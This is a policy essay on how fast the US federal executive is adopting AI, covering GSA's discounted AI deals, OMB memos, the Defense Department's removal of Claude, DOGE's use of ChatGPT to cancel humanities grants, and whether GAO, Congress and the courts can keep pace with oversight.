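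The deals, part of GSA's OneGov programme, let agencies skip two of the longest waits, the budget request and the full competition. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, giving about 3.4 million people access to the tools, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. The federal government has nearly three million civilian employees, so the total must include service members or count some people twice. Like Ueland's figure, it measures access.

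Officials also tried to change the incentives that make managers cautious. At the forum FedScoop covered, Anil Chaudhry, the Transportation Department's senior AI adviser, said career employees would not get into trouble for an "educated risk" that the agency could reverse.

In August 2025, GSA launched USAi, a free platform where agencies can compare AI models before choosing one. Staff can use it to chat, write code and summarise documents with models from several companies, and Martorana says its dashboards let agencies track performance. Chief information officers normally control which software an agency's staff may use, but some people hoped USAi would let GSA "bypass all these CIOs" and reach employees directly, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *USAi Platform Breaks Down Barriers to AI for Federal Workforce*.

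GSA also gave AI products priority in FedRAMP 20x, the newer track for cloud security approval. At the end of 2025, Martorana expected GSA to finish the first three AI approvals in January 2026, all at the "Low" level, which covers systems where a breach would do limited harm. Low approval would be enough for drafting a leaflet but not for the imagined claims tool, which would read medical evidence.

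### OMB's memos

OMB loosened its own rules in April 2025 with two memos, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. In the announcement (White House, 2025), federal chief information officer Greg Barbaccia blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow progress. According to MeriTalk, OMB recast agencies' chief AI officers, who had been responsible for managing risk, as "change agents and AI advocates".

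The change was smaller than this language suggests. For high-impact uses, agencies must still meet much the same safeguards as under the Biden administration, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. They can still waive some of these requirements but must now disclose waivers publicly. OMB also gave strong preference to American-made AI, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies*.

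OMB has since added rules as well as removing them. In December 2025, following an order by President Trump against what he called "woke AI", it told agencies to add requirements for "unbiased" AI to their contracts for language models. Companies that want to sell chatbots to agencies must now meet this additional White House condition.

Civilian agencies still find it hard to move from giving staff access to AI to integrating it into their work. At a conference in October 2026, 18 months after the memos, officials said scaling up AI tools was still a challenge, according to MeriTalk. The State Department estimated that its chatbot saved users about two hours a week, but the National Institutes of Health had moved from general productivity tools to applications built for specific jobs. A sales engineer from Dell told the conference that federal data were too chaotic for AI to work reliably.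 He sells equipment that might fix this, but his complaint matches GAO's findings on old systems.

Two McKinsey partners make a similar point in FedScoop's *Federal AI is moving past the pilot phase*. In their work with agencies, they see many leaders using AI for personal productivity or for isolated pilots that leave the surrounding process unchanged. McKinsey sells advice on redesigning such processes, so its partners have a reason to criticize them.

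### A British trial

Britain ran a large rollout before either GenAI.mil or the dollar deals. From October to December 2024, the Government Digital Service gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations. Copilot works inside programs the departments already had, such as Word and Outlook, so staff could start with little training and no new system.

Users estimated that the tool saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade found in its own trial of 1,000 licences that staff liked the tool, but it found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. The 26 minutes may also be too high, because people are poor judges of how long a task would otherwise have taken. The trial is good evidence that a government outside the United States can provide a chatbot quickly when it already uses the surrounding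 software, but it did not test whether AI could make decisions.

### The end of the dollar deals

The cheap American deals were temporary. OpenAI's ended on 30 September 2026, and agencies now pay half the commercial price for what they use until the end of 2028 (FedScoop, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic's $1 offer ended a month later and was replaced by a 40 percent discount (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google's $0.47 deal ran out on 15 November, and Google extended it again, to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

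The new prices depend on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Under the old deals an agency paid the same however many questions its staff asked. Now it pays for each question, and agents cost much more than chat because they take many steps to finish a task. Analysts at Gartner and Forrester warned that such costs are hard to predict and that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov*.

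In November 2026 GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, predicted that federal AI use would slow over the next eight to ten months as agencies began paying the full cost. ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal contracting, reported that he compared the government with private companies that had encouraged everyone to use AI and then limited how many tokens each employee could use per day. He suggested that agencies use cheaper models that they could run on their own computers, though foreign developers build many of these, which restricts their use in government.

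Thomas's forecast is one official's judgement, but the budget calendar gives it some support. Agencies began their 2027 budget plans before the dollar deals existed, so they could hardly have set aside money for token bills arriving in October 2026. Some will find savings elsewhere, and others will probably limit use until Congress gives them more money.

Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that use of Claude across federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year, which suggests that government adoption can be fast. Nobody outside the company has checked this figure, and nearly all of the growth came while Claude cost agencies almost nothing. Usage will be better evidence once agencies have paid by the token for a few months.

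### The order to remove Claude

The executive can also reverse adoption, as it tried to do with Anthropic. The company was the first developer of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI, to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Defense Department wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, but Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, according to Harris and Cho's brief for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

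Hegseth went further on 3 March. He used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude suppliers that pose a risk to its systems, and the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Contractors also had to stop using them in defence work.

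Two courts then reached different results. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down a separate designation the department had made under another statute. She also barred the administration from enforcing the wider cutoff, ruling that it had punished the company for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. By then most of Hegseth's 180 days had passed. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. It held that the act covers a supplier that builds restrictions into its product, whatever the supplier's motive. This ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

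The Defense Department confirmed in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The Pentagon's ban stands until the court acts. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

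Civilian agencies moved in the opposite direction. On 27 October GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic, which the president had told every agency to abandon in February. The week before, the health department had announced that it intended to buy Claude without a competition. Anthropic says weekly users of its government product have grown about eightfold since February, although the month of the president's order may have been an unusually low starting point.

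A president can take just a day to order agencies to stop using a tool, but the Defense Department, acting on its own leadership's order, took until about the end of its 180-day period, or longer, to remove it. An order that covered every agency on paper did not keep civilian agencies from using Claude after a court blocked the order. The dispute also exposed a constraint that appears in no federal rule. Anthropic restricted what the military could do with the most advanced models on its classified networks, and the department escaped those restrictions by changing suppliers.

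### Who can lift each constraint

Many of these constraints are the executive's own rules. If the president or an agency head can drop them at will, slow adoption offers little protection against a president who wants to adopt AI quickly. The table sorts the constraints by who can lift them.

| Constraint | Legal basis | Who can lift it | How fast | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear permission for staff | Agency policy | Agency head | A day | Hegseth's December 2025 memo |
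| Safeguards for high-impact uses | OMB memo | OMB for every agency; an agency's chief AI officer for one use, by waiver | About ten weeks to replace the Biden rules | The April 2025 memos |
| Authorization to operate | Federal information security law and OMB policy | The official responsible for the system can accept more risk; Congress can change the law | Days to months | ChatGPT's nine-month wait to join GenAI.mil |
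| Cloud security approval | FedRAMP, which Congress wrote into law in 2022 | GSA can change the process; Congress can end the requirement | Months | FedRAMP 20x |
| Competitive purchasing | Competition in Contracting Act and the FAR | The executive can rewrite much of the FAR; Congress can change the act | Weeks through an existing contract, up to two years without | The OneGov deals |
| Clearance for public questions | Paperwork Reduction Act | OMB for each request; Congress for the rule | Six to nine months | New questions for the claims tool |
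| Union contracts | Civil Service Reform Act | The president, if he can invoke national security | A day to order, more than a year in court | The March 2025 order |
| Limits set by the vendor | Contract terms and the model's training | The vendor, or an agency that changes vendor | About six months or more | Claude at the Defense Department |
| Money | The Constitution and yearly spending laws | Congress | About 18 months ahead | The $30 billion request for computing |
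| Claimants' rights | Due process, Administrative Procedure Act, Privacy Act | Congress for the statutes; nobody by order | Years | Idaho's Medicaid formula |
| Old databases | None | Engineers with money and time | Years | VA's health records, due in 2031 |
| Too few specialists | Partly pay and hiring law | Agencies, by recruiting | Months to years | The Responsible AI Division's empty posts |

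The suspicion is right about the first two rows, as OMB's replacement of the Biden rules shows most clearly. The new administration replaced them in about ten weeks and needed nobody's consent. It chose to keep most of the safeguards, perhaps because officials did not want a failed system either. But a later White House could drop them just as quickly, and a claimant could do little about it in court. Since a 1954 Supreme Court decision, courts have generally held agencies to their own formal regulations until the agencies change them, but an OMB memo isn't a regulation.

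The statutes in the middle of the table give the executive more room than their names suggest. The Competition in Contracting Act lets an agency skip a full competition when its need is unusually urgent. The Civil Service Reform Act contains the national security exception that President Trump used against the unions. Hegseth removed Claude under a law Congress passed to protect government supply chains. In each case officials have to justify the exception, but they can act first and defend it in court afterwards.

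An order cannot lift the constraints of money, claimants' rights, old databases and scarce specialists. It cannot appropriate $30 billion, change the meaning of due process or translate a COBOL system into a modern language. Civilian agencies still have trouble getting beyond pilots despite OMB's memos and GSA's nearly free tools, which is consistent with these limits.

The executive's control is therefore greatest over access and use, and weakest over integration with decisions about the public. GenAI.mil needed clear permission, security approval and a contract that the department had already signed. The claims tool would need almost every constraint in the table to be lifted. Premise 3, that the causes of slowness will persist, holds reasonably well for systems held back by the constraints in the last four rows, and badly for systems that face only those in the first few.

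Several of the constraints that are easiest to lift are ones that Congress or OMB created to protect people. The head of the benefits agency could have the claims tool's impact assessment waived within weeks, as long as the agency disclosed the waiver, and an official could accept the security risk soon after. Connecting the tool to claimants' records would still take years if the database were old enough. If the agency dropped the safeguards early to save time, it would have no assessment to consult when the tool was finally connected and began to process real claims.

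## Fast adoption in a few offices

Cancelling grants takes far less time than deploying the imagined claims tool. A few officials with a list of grants and a chatbot can choose which ones to end within days, and the agency's head can send the letters. Premise 1, that the oversight lag depends on what the executive uses, doesn't specify how many officials have to use it, but the inertia argument assumes that most of the government must.

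### What a small team can and cannot do

Many government actions depend on one decision about a list, such as which contracts to end, which employees to dismiss or which charities to audit. To act quickly, a team needs the list, a rule for sorting it and a superior who will sign the result. AI can do the sorting, and the president's backing usually secures the signature. The rest of the agency does not need to adopt AI, and officials who might have objected to the decision or delayed it may learn of it only when the letters go out.

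Lasting control is much harder to gain. The Social Security Administration pays about 70 million people every month. A team that freezes some of those payments does not gain ongoing power to decide who qualifies. To do that, it would need a tool inside the case system, staff who follow the tool's output, and engineers who update it when the law changes. Slow integration therefore still offers some protection against a government that runs benefits, taxes or policing through AI on one leader's terms.

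A single action can do lasting damage, though, because a research project that has lost its staff does not restart when a judge rules the cancellation unlawful. The danger a small team poses depends heavily on how fast somebody can reverse its actions.

### How DOGE got access

DOGE, which Elon Musk led in early 2025, is the best-documented American example of such a team. President Trump created it on 20 January 2025 by an executive order that renamed the US Digital Service, a White House technology unit from the Obama years. The order told agency heads to set up DOGE teams in their agencies and to give DOGE access to unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. DOGE's authority came from the president. Congress had not made it a department or given it power over other agencies' money, and agency heads formally approved much of what its staff wanted.

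This arrangement avoided most of the steps that the claims tool would face. An authorization to operate covers a system, so a new employee who gets an account on an existing system mainly needs the agency's permission. Nobody has to connect a new tool to an old database if DOGE's staff can log in and take out the records they want.

Privacy law was a bigger obstacle. In early February the American Constitution Society, a liberal legal group, published *A Unitary Executive on Steroids Threatens to Crush the Constitution* (2025), an opinion piece about DOGE's attempt to get into the Treasury's payment systems. It warned that DOGE could expose the financial details of millions of people, and raised the possibility that the president would use the systems to stop payments Congress had approved. The facts were still unclear when it was written.

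Judges restricted DOGE's access at the Treasury within days. At the Social Security Administration, a federal judge in Maryland blocked access to personal records on 20 March 2025. The Supreme Court lifted the block 11 weeks later, on 6 June, while the lawsuit continued.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a small federal agency that supports historical research, museums and state humanities councils. Outside experts normally assess applications before the agency's chair makes the awards. Between 1 and 3 April 2025, NEH cancelled more than 1,400 grants awarded under the Biden administration.

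DOGE staff had chosen which grants to cancel. They gave ChatGPT cursory descriptions of the grants and asked whether each project related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), according to *The Devil Made Me Do It Defense Rejected*, SDNY Blog's account of the ruling that followed. ChatGPT answered with short explanations, which DOGE used as reasons for cancelling. Judge Colleen McMahon found that there had been no "meaningful review" of whether the explanations made sense. Rogelberg reports that one of the cancelled grants was $350,000 for a museum to replace its heating and air-conditioning system.

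The method required very little from the agency. Short descriptions fit into a chat window, so nobody had to link ChatGPT to NEH's databases. GSA's one-dollar deal for ChatGPT was still four months away. DOGE and agency officials coordinated their review in a spreadsheet they could all edit.

Although Michael McDonald was NEH's acting chairman, McMahon concluded that DOGE officials "exercised decisive authority over the selection and termination" of the grants. McDonald's own sworn statements were part of the evidence for DOGE's role.

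The government also argued in its defence that if anyone had sorted grants by viewpoint, ChatGPT had. McMahon compared this with the comedian Flip Wilson's character Geraldine Jones, who blamed the devil for whatever she did. DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, so the judge treated ChatGPT's choices as the government's own. O'Keefe and his co-authors fear that AI agents will make it unclear who is responsible for an action. Here the court readily assigned responsibility once the plaintiffs had the records, but getting them took most of a year.

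### From cancellation to remedy

The table counts from 1 April 2025. Most of the dates come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a case history that law students and lawyers maintain.

| Date | Event | Days elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 April 2025 | NEH cancels more than 1,400 grants | 0 |
| 12 May 2025 | The Authors Guild and several scholars sue | 41 |
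| 25 July 2025 | McMahon suspends the cancellations and freezes the money | 115 |
| 18 December 2025 | She orders the government to hand over DOGE's internal records | 261 |
| 7 May 2026 | She rules the cancellations unconstitutional and orders NEH to rescind them | 401 |
| 6 July 2026 | The government appeals | 461 |
| 24 July 2026 | NPR reports that nobody knows when grantees will get their money | 479 |

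The July 2025 ruling was a preliminary injunction, which protects people who will probably win until the court decides the case. It barred NEH from giving the scholars' money to anyone else. The Authors Guild explained that McMahon did not order NEH to pay because she believed only the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government, could do that. According to the Guild, NEH then refused to release further funds while the lawsuit was pending, which left the scholars without money to work with despite the ruling.

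Establishing what had happened took much of the next nine months. The government had produced only 23 documents from NEH to explain a decision about some 1,400 grants. McMahon ruled that the record had to cover material from DOGE, OMB and GSA, including the shared spreadsheet. Officials handed over about 3,700 documents in January 2026 but withheld 96 more until she ordered their release in February. The plaintiffs built their case on these documents and on sworn interviews with DOGE staff, and on 6 March they asked for a final ruling, according to the American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026).

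McMahon ruled in May that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no lawful power to make them. PBS News' *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* quotes her calling them "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination".

Even this did not restore the money automatically. Under NEH's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards*, grantees must submit a form, answer any questions about their project and budget, and wait for a revised notice. Research administrators in NCURA's online discussion *NEH Reinstatements* (2026) were working to a 30-day deadline for applying. In late July, Veltman (2026) reported in *NEH announces $41M in new grants* that it was still unclear when NEH would pay. Meanwhile, the agency was spending nearly a third of its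 new round of grants on projects for the country's 250th anniversary.

The cancellations took three days, and the final judgment came 13 months later. The delay is shorter if measured to the injunction on day 115, which preserved the money, but a frozen account was hardly a remedy for a scholar who had planned a year's work around the grant.

Some grantees did much better. The July injunction from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) lists earlier orders that had restored NEH grants to a few organisations and to researchers at the University of California. On 23 June 2025, 83 days after the first NEH cancellations, Judge Rita Lin, who later ruled for Anthropic, ordered three agencies to reinstate grants in the California case. The administration challenged her order up to the Supreme Court, which on 16 November 2026 declined to hear the case, according to CBS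 News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) reports that the agencies had by then restored almost all the university's grants.

Lin and McMahon both thought the cancellations probably violated the First Amendment. The California researchers got relief much sooner largely because Lin was willing to order reinstatement. The wait for relief therefore depended more on which court could order payment than on how officials had chosen which grants to cancel.

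### Law enforcement and the uses that lost their label

Policing needs the deep integration that DOGE lacked, and some federal law-enforcement offices already have part of it. The FBI has kept national collections of fingerprints and photographs for decades, so a matching tool has data to work on immediately. Brookings finds that 170 of the Justice Department's AI uses (54 percent of its 2025 inventory) support law enforcement, as do 86 of the Department of Homeland Security's (36 percent).

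FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* gives a higher share for Justice, 62 percent, because it counts only the uses the department had deployed. It also reports that the FBI's list grew from 19 uses in 2024 to 50 in 2025. Law enforcement uses rose from 15 to 27, so most of the growth was in other work, such as transcription and redaction tools. Some of the growth may reflect fuller reporting.

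The FBI labelled nine of its AI uses high-impact, including facial recognition, biometric matching across large datasets and automatic vehicle identification. It had not finished the required assessments of bias, safety and performance when the inventory came out, although agencies had until April 2026 to meet the minimum safeguards. The Justice Department also says it withheld some information from the inventory. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained to FEDagent that the entries gave little idea of how well the tools worked or who was checking them.

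The nine Justice Department uses that lost their high-risk label between 2024 and 2025 also concern law enforcement. The 32 downgraded uses across the government include machine learning that sorts threats at FBI field offices and tools that support investigations. The usual explanation for a downgrade is that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. That may be accurate, since an FBI agent still reads a tip and decides whether to open a case, but the software affects which tips the agent reads first, and perhaps which ones nobody reads in time.

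The change of label matters because the extra reporting on testing, monitoring and appeals applies only to high-impact uses. More than nine uses may have been relabelled, because Brookings could match only some of the entries between the two years.

The NEH scholars learned what had happened and when from their termination letters, but a person whom software has moved to the top of a list of suspects gets no notice. If agents investigate her and find nothing, she may never learn that they looked, and no court will see the case. The time between action and remedy, which is 401 days or more for the grants, can't be measured in such cases. Some police uses of AI are more visible. Rogelberg mentions a system that the Bureau of Prisons is developing to predict misconduct by new inmates and set their security levels, and an inmate will at least know his level.

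### Defence and intelligence

Outsiders usually don't have even an inventory entry for military and intelligence uses of AI. GenAI.mil is visible because the Pentagon advertises it. According to Rogelberg, the department also announced partnerships in May 2026 with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Oracle, to use their AI operationally. Neither fact shows how much commanders rely on AI when they choose targets or plan raids. Press reports that the military used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro suggest that a small planning team can use a commercial model for a very consequential action, but they don't establish how much Claude contributed. There is even less public evidence about the intelligence agencies, so saying they adopt AI slowly is as much a guess as saying they adopt it quickly.

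One use of AI, drafting reports to Congress, affects oversight directly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says AI can draft a report in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Congress required about 1,400 such reports from the department in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to GAO figures that Rogelberg cites. Faster drafting could bring legislators information sooner, but it could also fill their offices with fluent reports that the officials responsible have barely read. Jacob Glassman said one Pentagon team had called its AI-written report its best in five years, but nobody outside the department has tested that judgement.

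### Did AI make DOGE fast?

A defender of the inertia argument can reply that DOGE moved quickly because the president backed it and its staff were willing to act first and defend their decisions later. There is good evidence for this. Agencies cancelled more than $900 million in grants to University of California researchers in the first seven months of 2025, choosing many of them by searching for words such as "diversity" and "climate change". The researchers' lawyers say these searches picked out a study of leaf diversity and aquatic insects. According to CalMatters, the Department of Energy aimed its cuts at states that had voted for Kamala Harris. Choosing grants that way does not require AI.

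NEH could probably have managed without a chatbot too. At five minutes each, 1,400 descriptions would take one official about 117 hours, or three weeks, and a team of five less than a week. ChatGPT saved DOGE a few days of reading and the work of writing reasons.

Another part of the reply is that much of what DOGE did is contested or undone. Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End 'DEI' Grants* notes that DOGE claimed to have cancelled $110 billion in grants and contracts, and that the real savings may have been far smaller. By November 2025 the government's personnel chief said that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body. A team that lasted so briefly could not run the benefit system, which supports the view that lasting control needs integration.

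But "undone" is too strong for many of the cases. More than 100 lawsuits have challenged the administration's education policies, over 30 of them about funding, according to Education Week's *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule* (2026). Judges have often ruled against the government, though most of the cases continue and could take years. In September 2026 one judge held that the Education Department had unlawfully cancelled teacher-training grants, but she did not restore the money because she had already decided, as McMahon had at first, that such claims belong in the Court of Federal Claims. Delay alone can also cause funds to be lost. OMB is withholding more than $465 million in education research funds that will expire on 30 September 2027 if the agency has not spent them.

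AI therefore contributed little in the grant cases, but it would contribute more with a longer list. At five minutes each, a million asylum files or benefit records would take one person about 40 years of full-time work. A small team could not review them by hand, however strongly the president backed it, and a keyword search could judge them only crudely. A language model can read them all and attach a written reason to each. If officials treat those reasons as sufficient, as DOGE did, there is almost no limit on how many people a small office can act against. The team would still need the files, so for action on that scale, the fights over DOGE's access to Social Security records matter more than the grant cancellations.

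DOGE's crude use of ChatGPT also helped its opponents. McMahon could protect all the grantees in one order because NEH had cancelled their grants for the same reasons, and a single prompt was strong evidence of viewpoint discrimination. If a better system had read each full application and written a separate, plausible objection to each project, the scholars would have found it much harder to sue as a class, and a court might have had to examine 1,400 sets of reasons one at a time.

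## Whether the overseers are slower still

The humanities case shows how far a few officials can outpace a court. But premise 4 of the inertia argument, that the overseers are not slower still, is about overseers in general. It depends on how much they can review as well as on how much the executive does, so the executive's slowness alone doesn't show that overseers can keep up.

### A model of the gap

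Suppose, for illustration, that the executive takes 1,000 actions a year that deserve review and that overseers review all of them. AI then raises the number of these actions by 20 percent a year, while the number of reviews stays flat. The executive takes 1,200 actions in the first year, 1,440 in the second and 1,728 in the third, or 4,368 in total. Overseers review 3,000 of these, so 1,368 go unreviewed. The table shows the same calculation for other rates.

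| Executive's actions | Overseers' reviews | Unreviewed over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Up 20% a year | Flat | 1,368 |
| Up 20% a year | Up 10% a year | 727 |
| Up 20% a year | Up 20% a year | 0 |
| Up 5% a year | Flat | 310 |
| Up 5% a year | Down 4% a year | 544 |
| Flat | Down 4% a year | 234 |

The table omits the starting date because it does not affect the totals. Starting the growth five years later only delays the same 1,368 unreviewed actions by five years. A late start therefore supports the claim that the lag is "distant", and slow growth supports the claim that it is "overstated". Equal growth on both sides closes the gap, however fast the executive moves. In the last row, a gap opens even though the executive does not speed up, because the overseers are shrinking.

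The model gives every action equal weight, so a cancelled museum grant counts as much as a military raid. It also does not account for how many cases one ruling can affect. Judge McMahon's order covered every cancelled humanities grant, whereas the Australian tribunal ruling against Robodebt in 2017 helped one claimant, and the scheme ran for 32 more months.

Overseers have never reviewed everything. Auditors check samples, and the chance of being checked gives officials a reason to be careful. A falling share of reviewed actions may do little harm until that chance becomes too small to worry them. Nobody counts reviewable actions, so the model cannot estimate the real gap, but evidence on staff, tools and access to records can suggest which rows are closest to the truth.

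### Staff and money

GAO publishes the fullest figures of any overseer. Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, told senators that GAO had the equivalent of 3,556 full-time staff in fiscal year 2025 and 3,353 in 2026. She asked for 5.9 percent more money for 2027, but that would pay for 3,210 staff, about 10 percent fewer than at the end of 2024. Congress had held GAO's appropriation flat since 2024 while pay and health insurance costs rose, and salaries and benefits take up about four fifths of the budget.

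FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures* reports that almost 200 employees had left the agency. The losses were particularly heavy in the group that runs GAO's computer systems and has to introduce AI for the auditors. Orice Williams Brown, the acting head of GAO, warned the House that with fewer staff the agency may take longer to start new audits.

She hopes that AI will shorten parts of an audit, which could make up for the missing staff. If staff numbers fall by 4 percent in a year, each remaining employee has to do about 4 percent more work to maintain GAO's output. If the executive's actions also grow by 20 percent, each has to do 25 percent more to keep up. GAO is using some AI tools and testing others, but Brown's testimony doesn't include an overall figure for the time they save.

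GAO could shrink much faster. In 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved, on a 34–28 party-line vote, a bill that would cut its funding by 25 percent to $611.9 million. According to Roll Call, the bill would also bar GAO from suing when a president unlawfully withholds money that Congress has approved. House Appropriations Democrats, who opposed the bill, say it would eliminate more than 1,000 GAO jobs while raising House members' office budgets by $50 million. But a committee vote doesn't reliably predict final funding. The year before, GAO faced a proposed 40 percent cut and ended up with about the same money as before.

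The White House budget office (OMB) hopes to grow from about 500 employees to 675, according to *White House budget director advocates more funding for own agency* (Shutt, 2026). Its director, Russell Vought, told a House panel that he was also trying to invest in technology to do OMB's work better. The agency still had much of an extra $100 million Congress gave it in 2025. The Defense Department's request for AI computing, close to $30 billion, is about 35 times GAO's entire budget request.

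These comparisons favour the executive, but GAO is still more than six times as large as OMB, and many agencies have lost far more staff than GAO has. Congress also decides how much money each side gets. The White House asked for $45 million for DOGE, and congressional negotiators agreed on $8 million for the account that would fund it, according to FedScoop's *Executive branch budget pact includes IT investments, less for DOGE*. Vought testified that OMB had not known about staff shortages at a health programme for people affected by the September 11 attacks, and that it could not know everything that happens in the agencies. The White House will have trouble directing agencies quickly if it doesn't know what is happening in them.

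### AI in Congress and the courts

Congress has adopted chatbots at about the same time as the agencies it oversees. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and about half are now in use, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Staff use chatbots to write speeches, sort constituents' letters and draft amendments. One appropriations subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help lawmakers prepare their questions. People familiar with the House's operations said it moved fast partly to keep pace with the executive.

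House rules forbid staff to enter constituents' personal information into a chatbot or to let AI finalise legislation. In practice each office decides for itself, and most staff told The Washington Post, in reporting carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that they did not know the rules. Nobody could name anyone the House or Senate had punished for breaking them. In the summer of 2026 an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer into the public record of the defence bill, including the time and the words "Claude responded".

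Loose rules make it easy for staff to start using a chatbot, but Congress is slow to approve new tools. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) told a House subcommittee that every new product goes through the same security assessment, whatever its risk. Approval often takes more than a year, and some applicants never receive a formal answer. The House's AI centre had no dedicated staff or money. Wilson works for the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures use technology, and was asking Congress to fund an office the foundation had proposed. That gave her a reason to stress the problems, but she is also a former House committee official and trains House staff.

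In 2026, three chatbots became the first tools approved for use with official Senate data, under a policy from October 2025. According to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*, the Senate has not published that policy, and neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools. Civilian agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses. Although the inventory is flawed, it lets outsiders follow the executive's progress more easily than Congress's.

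Lead time, the time overseers need to gain a capability once they decide to get it, can thus exceed a year in the House before anyone has used the tool. The Congressional Research Service, which writes analyses for lawmakers, has spent years testing AI on bill summaries and still has thousands of bills to summarise. The head of its parent library said that the service could not risk a single wrong citation. Wilson thinks no AI system can meet this standard. Her objection is fair for summaries that a person will check, but an error in research that both parties trust would harm the service more than a garbled amendment harmed Luna's office.

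Chatbots therefore give the executive little advantage over Congress. The executive's real advantage is that one person can tell millions of employees to use them, as Defense Secretary Hegseth did. No one can give such an order to the 535 members of Congress, who also disagree about whether they want to check the president. O'Keefe and colleagues see that division as a reason to expect AI to favour the executive.

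Courts have less freedom to speed up. The federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 warns against handing core work, such as deciding cases, to AI. That year two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors after staff members used chatbots. Better research tools might shorten the time it takes to write an opinion but not the dispute over evidence, which took up much of the humanities case.

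More judges would help, but adding them requires a law, which the president can veto. In December 2024 President Biden vetoed a bill to create 66 judgeships over about ten years. *Unbalanced Powers*, a March 2026 opinion essay in Persuasion, says the courts have begun to set limits on President Trump but have been "slow and late to the game".

The executive has even more direct power over inspectors general. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A judge later ruled that he had illegally dismissed the eight who sued, but she did not reinstate them. An inspector general's office with the best audit software can still lose the person who decides what it investigates.

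### Records that never arrive

In 2025 GAO had 39 open investigations into whether the administration was unlawfully withholding money. Gene Dodaro, who led GAO at the time, told senators that OMB was not responding to questions. "We can only be as efficient as we can get the information," he said, according to E&E News. AI can help auditors read large numbers of records quickly, but only if agencies hand them over.

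GAO also struggled to get information for its review of DOGE. It asked the White House and 25 agencies about DOGE staff, according to NOTUS's *Congress' Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE*. The White House and 10 agencies did not provide everything it requested. More than a year after DOGE began work, GAO still could not determine whether DOGE staff had completed their ethics training or filed the required financial disclosures, MeriTalk reports. In a related inquiry into DOGE's access to sensitive data, a lawyer for the health department told GAO that the department wanted "to close out the engagement", according to the Daily Herald.

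Agencies resisted GAO before 2025 too. Between May and November 2024, the Defense Department took an average of 42 days to comment on draft reports, against a deadline of 30, and GAO published three reports without waiting for its comments. The Biden administration's Education Department regularly delayed handing over information until members of Congress intervened, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog*. More recently, OMB has refused to hold the meetings it used to hold with GAO. The House bill would make such resistance safer by limiting GAO's power to sue for records, according to *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability*, a letter from the advocacy group POGO.

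GAO can work quickly when it needs no records. On a Friday night in September 2026, President Trump announced that he would withhold more than $800 million that Congress had approved. The following Tuesday, GAO told Congress that he could not lawfully hold the money past the end of the fiscal year, which was the next day. But the House was out of session until after the November election, and Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* describes congressional action as "all but impossible". GAO's speed made little difference because the president had chosen a time when Congress could hardly act on its review.

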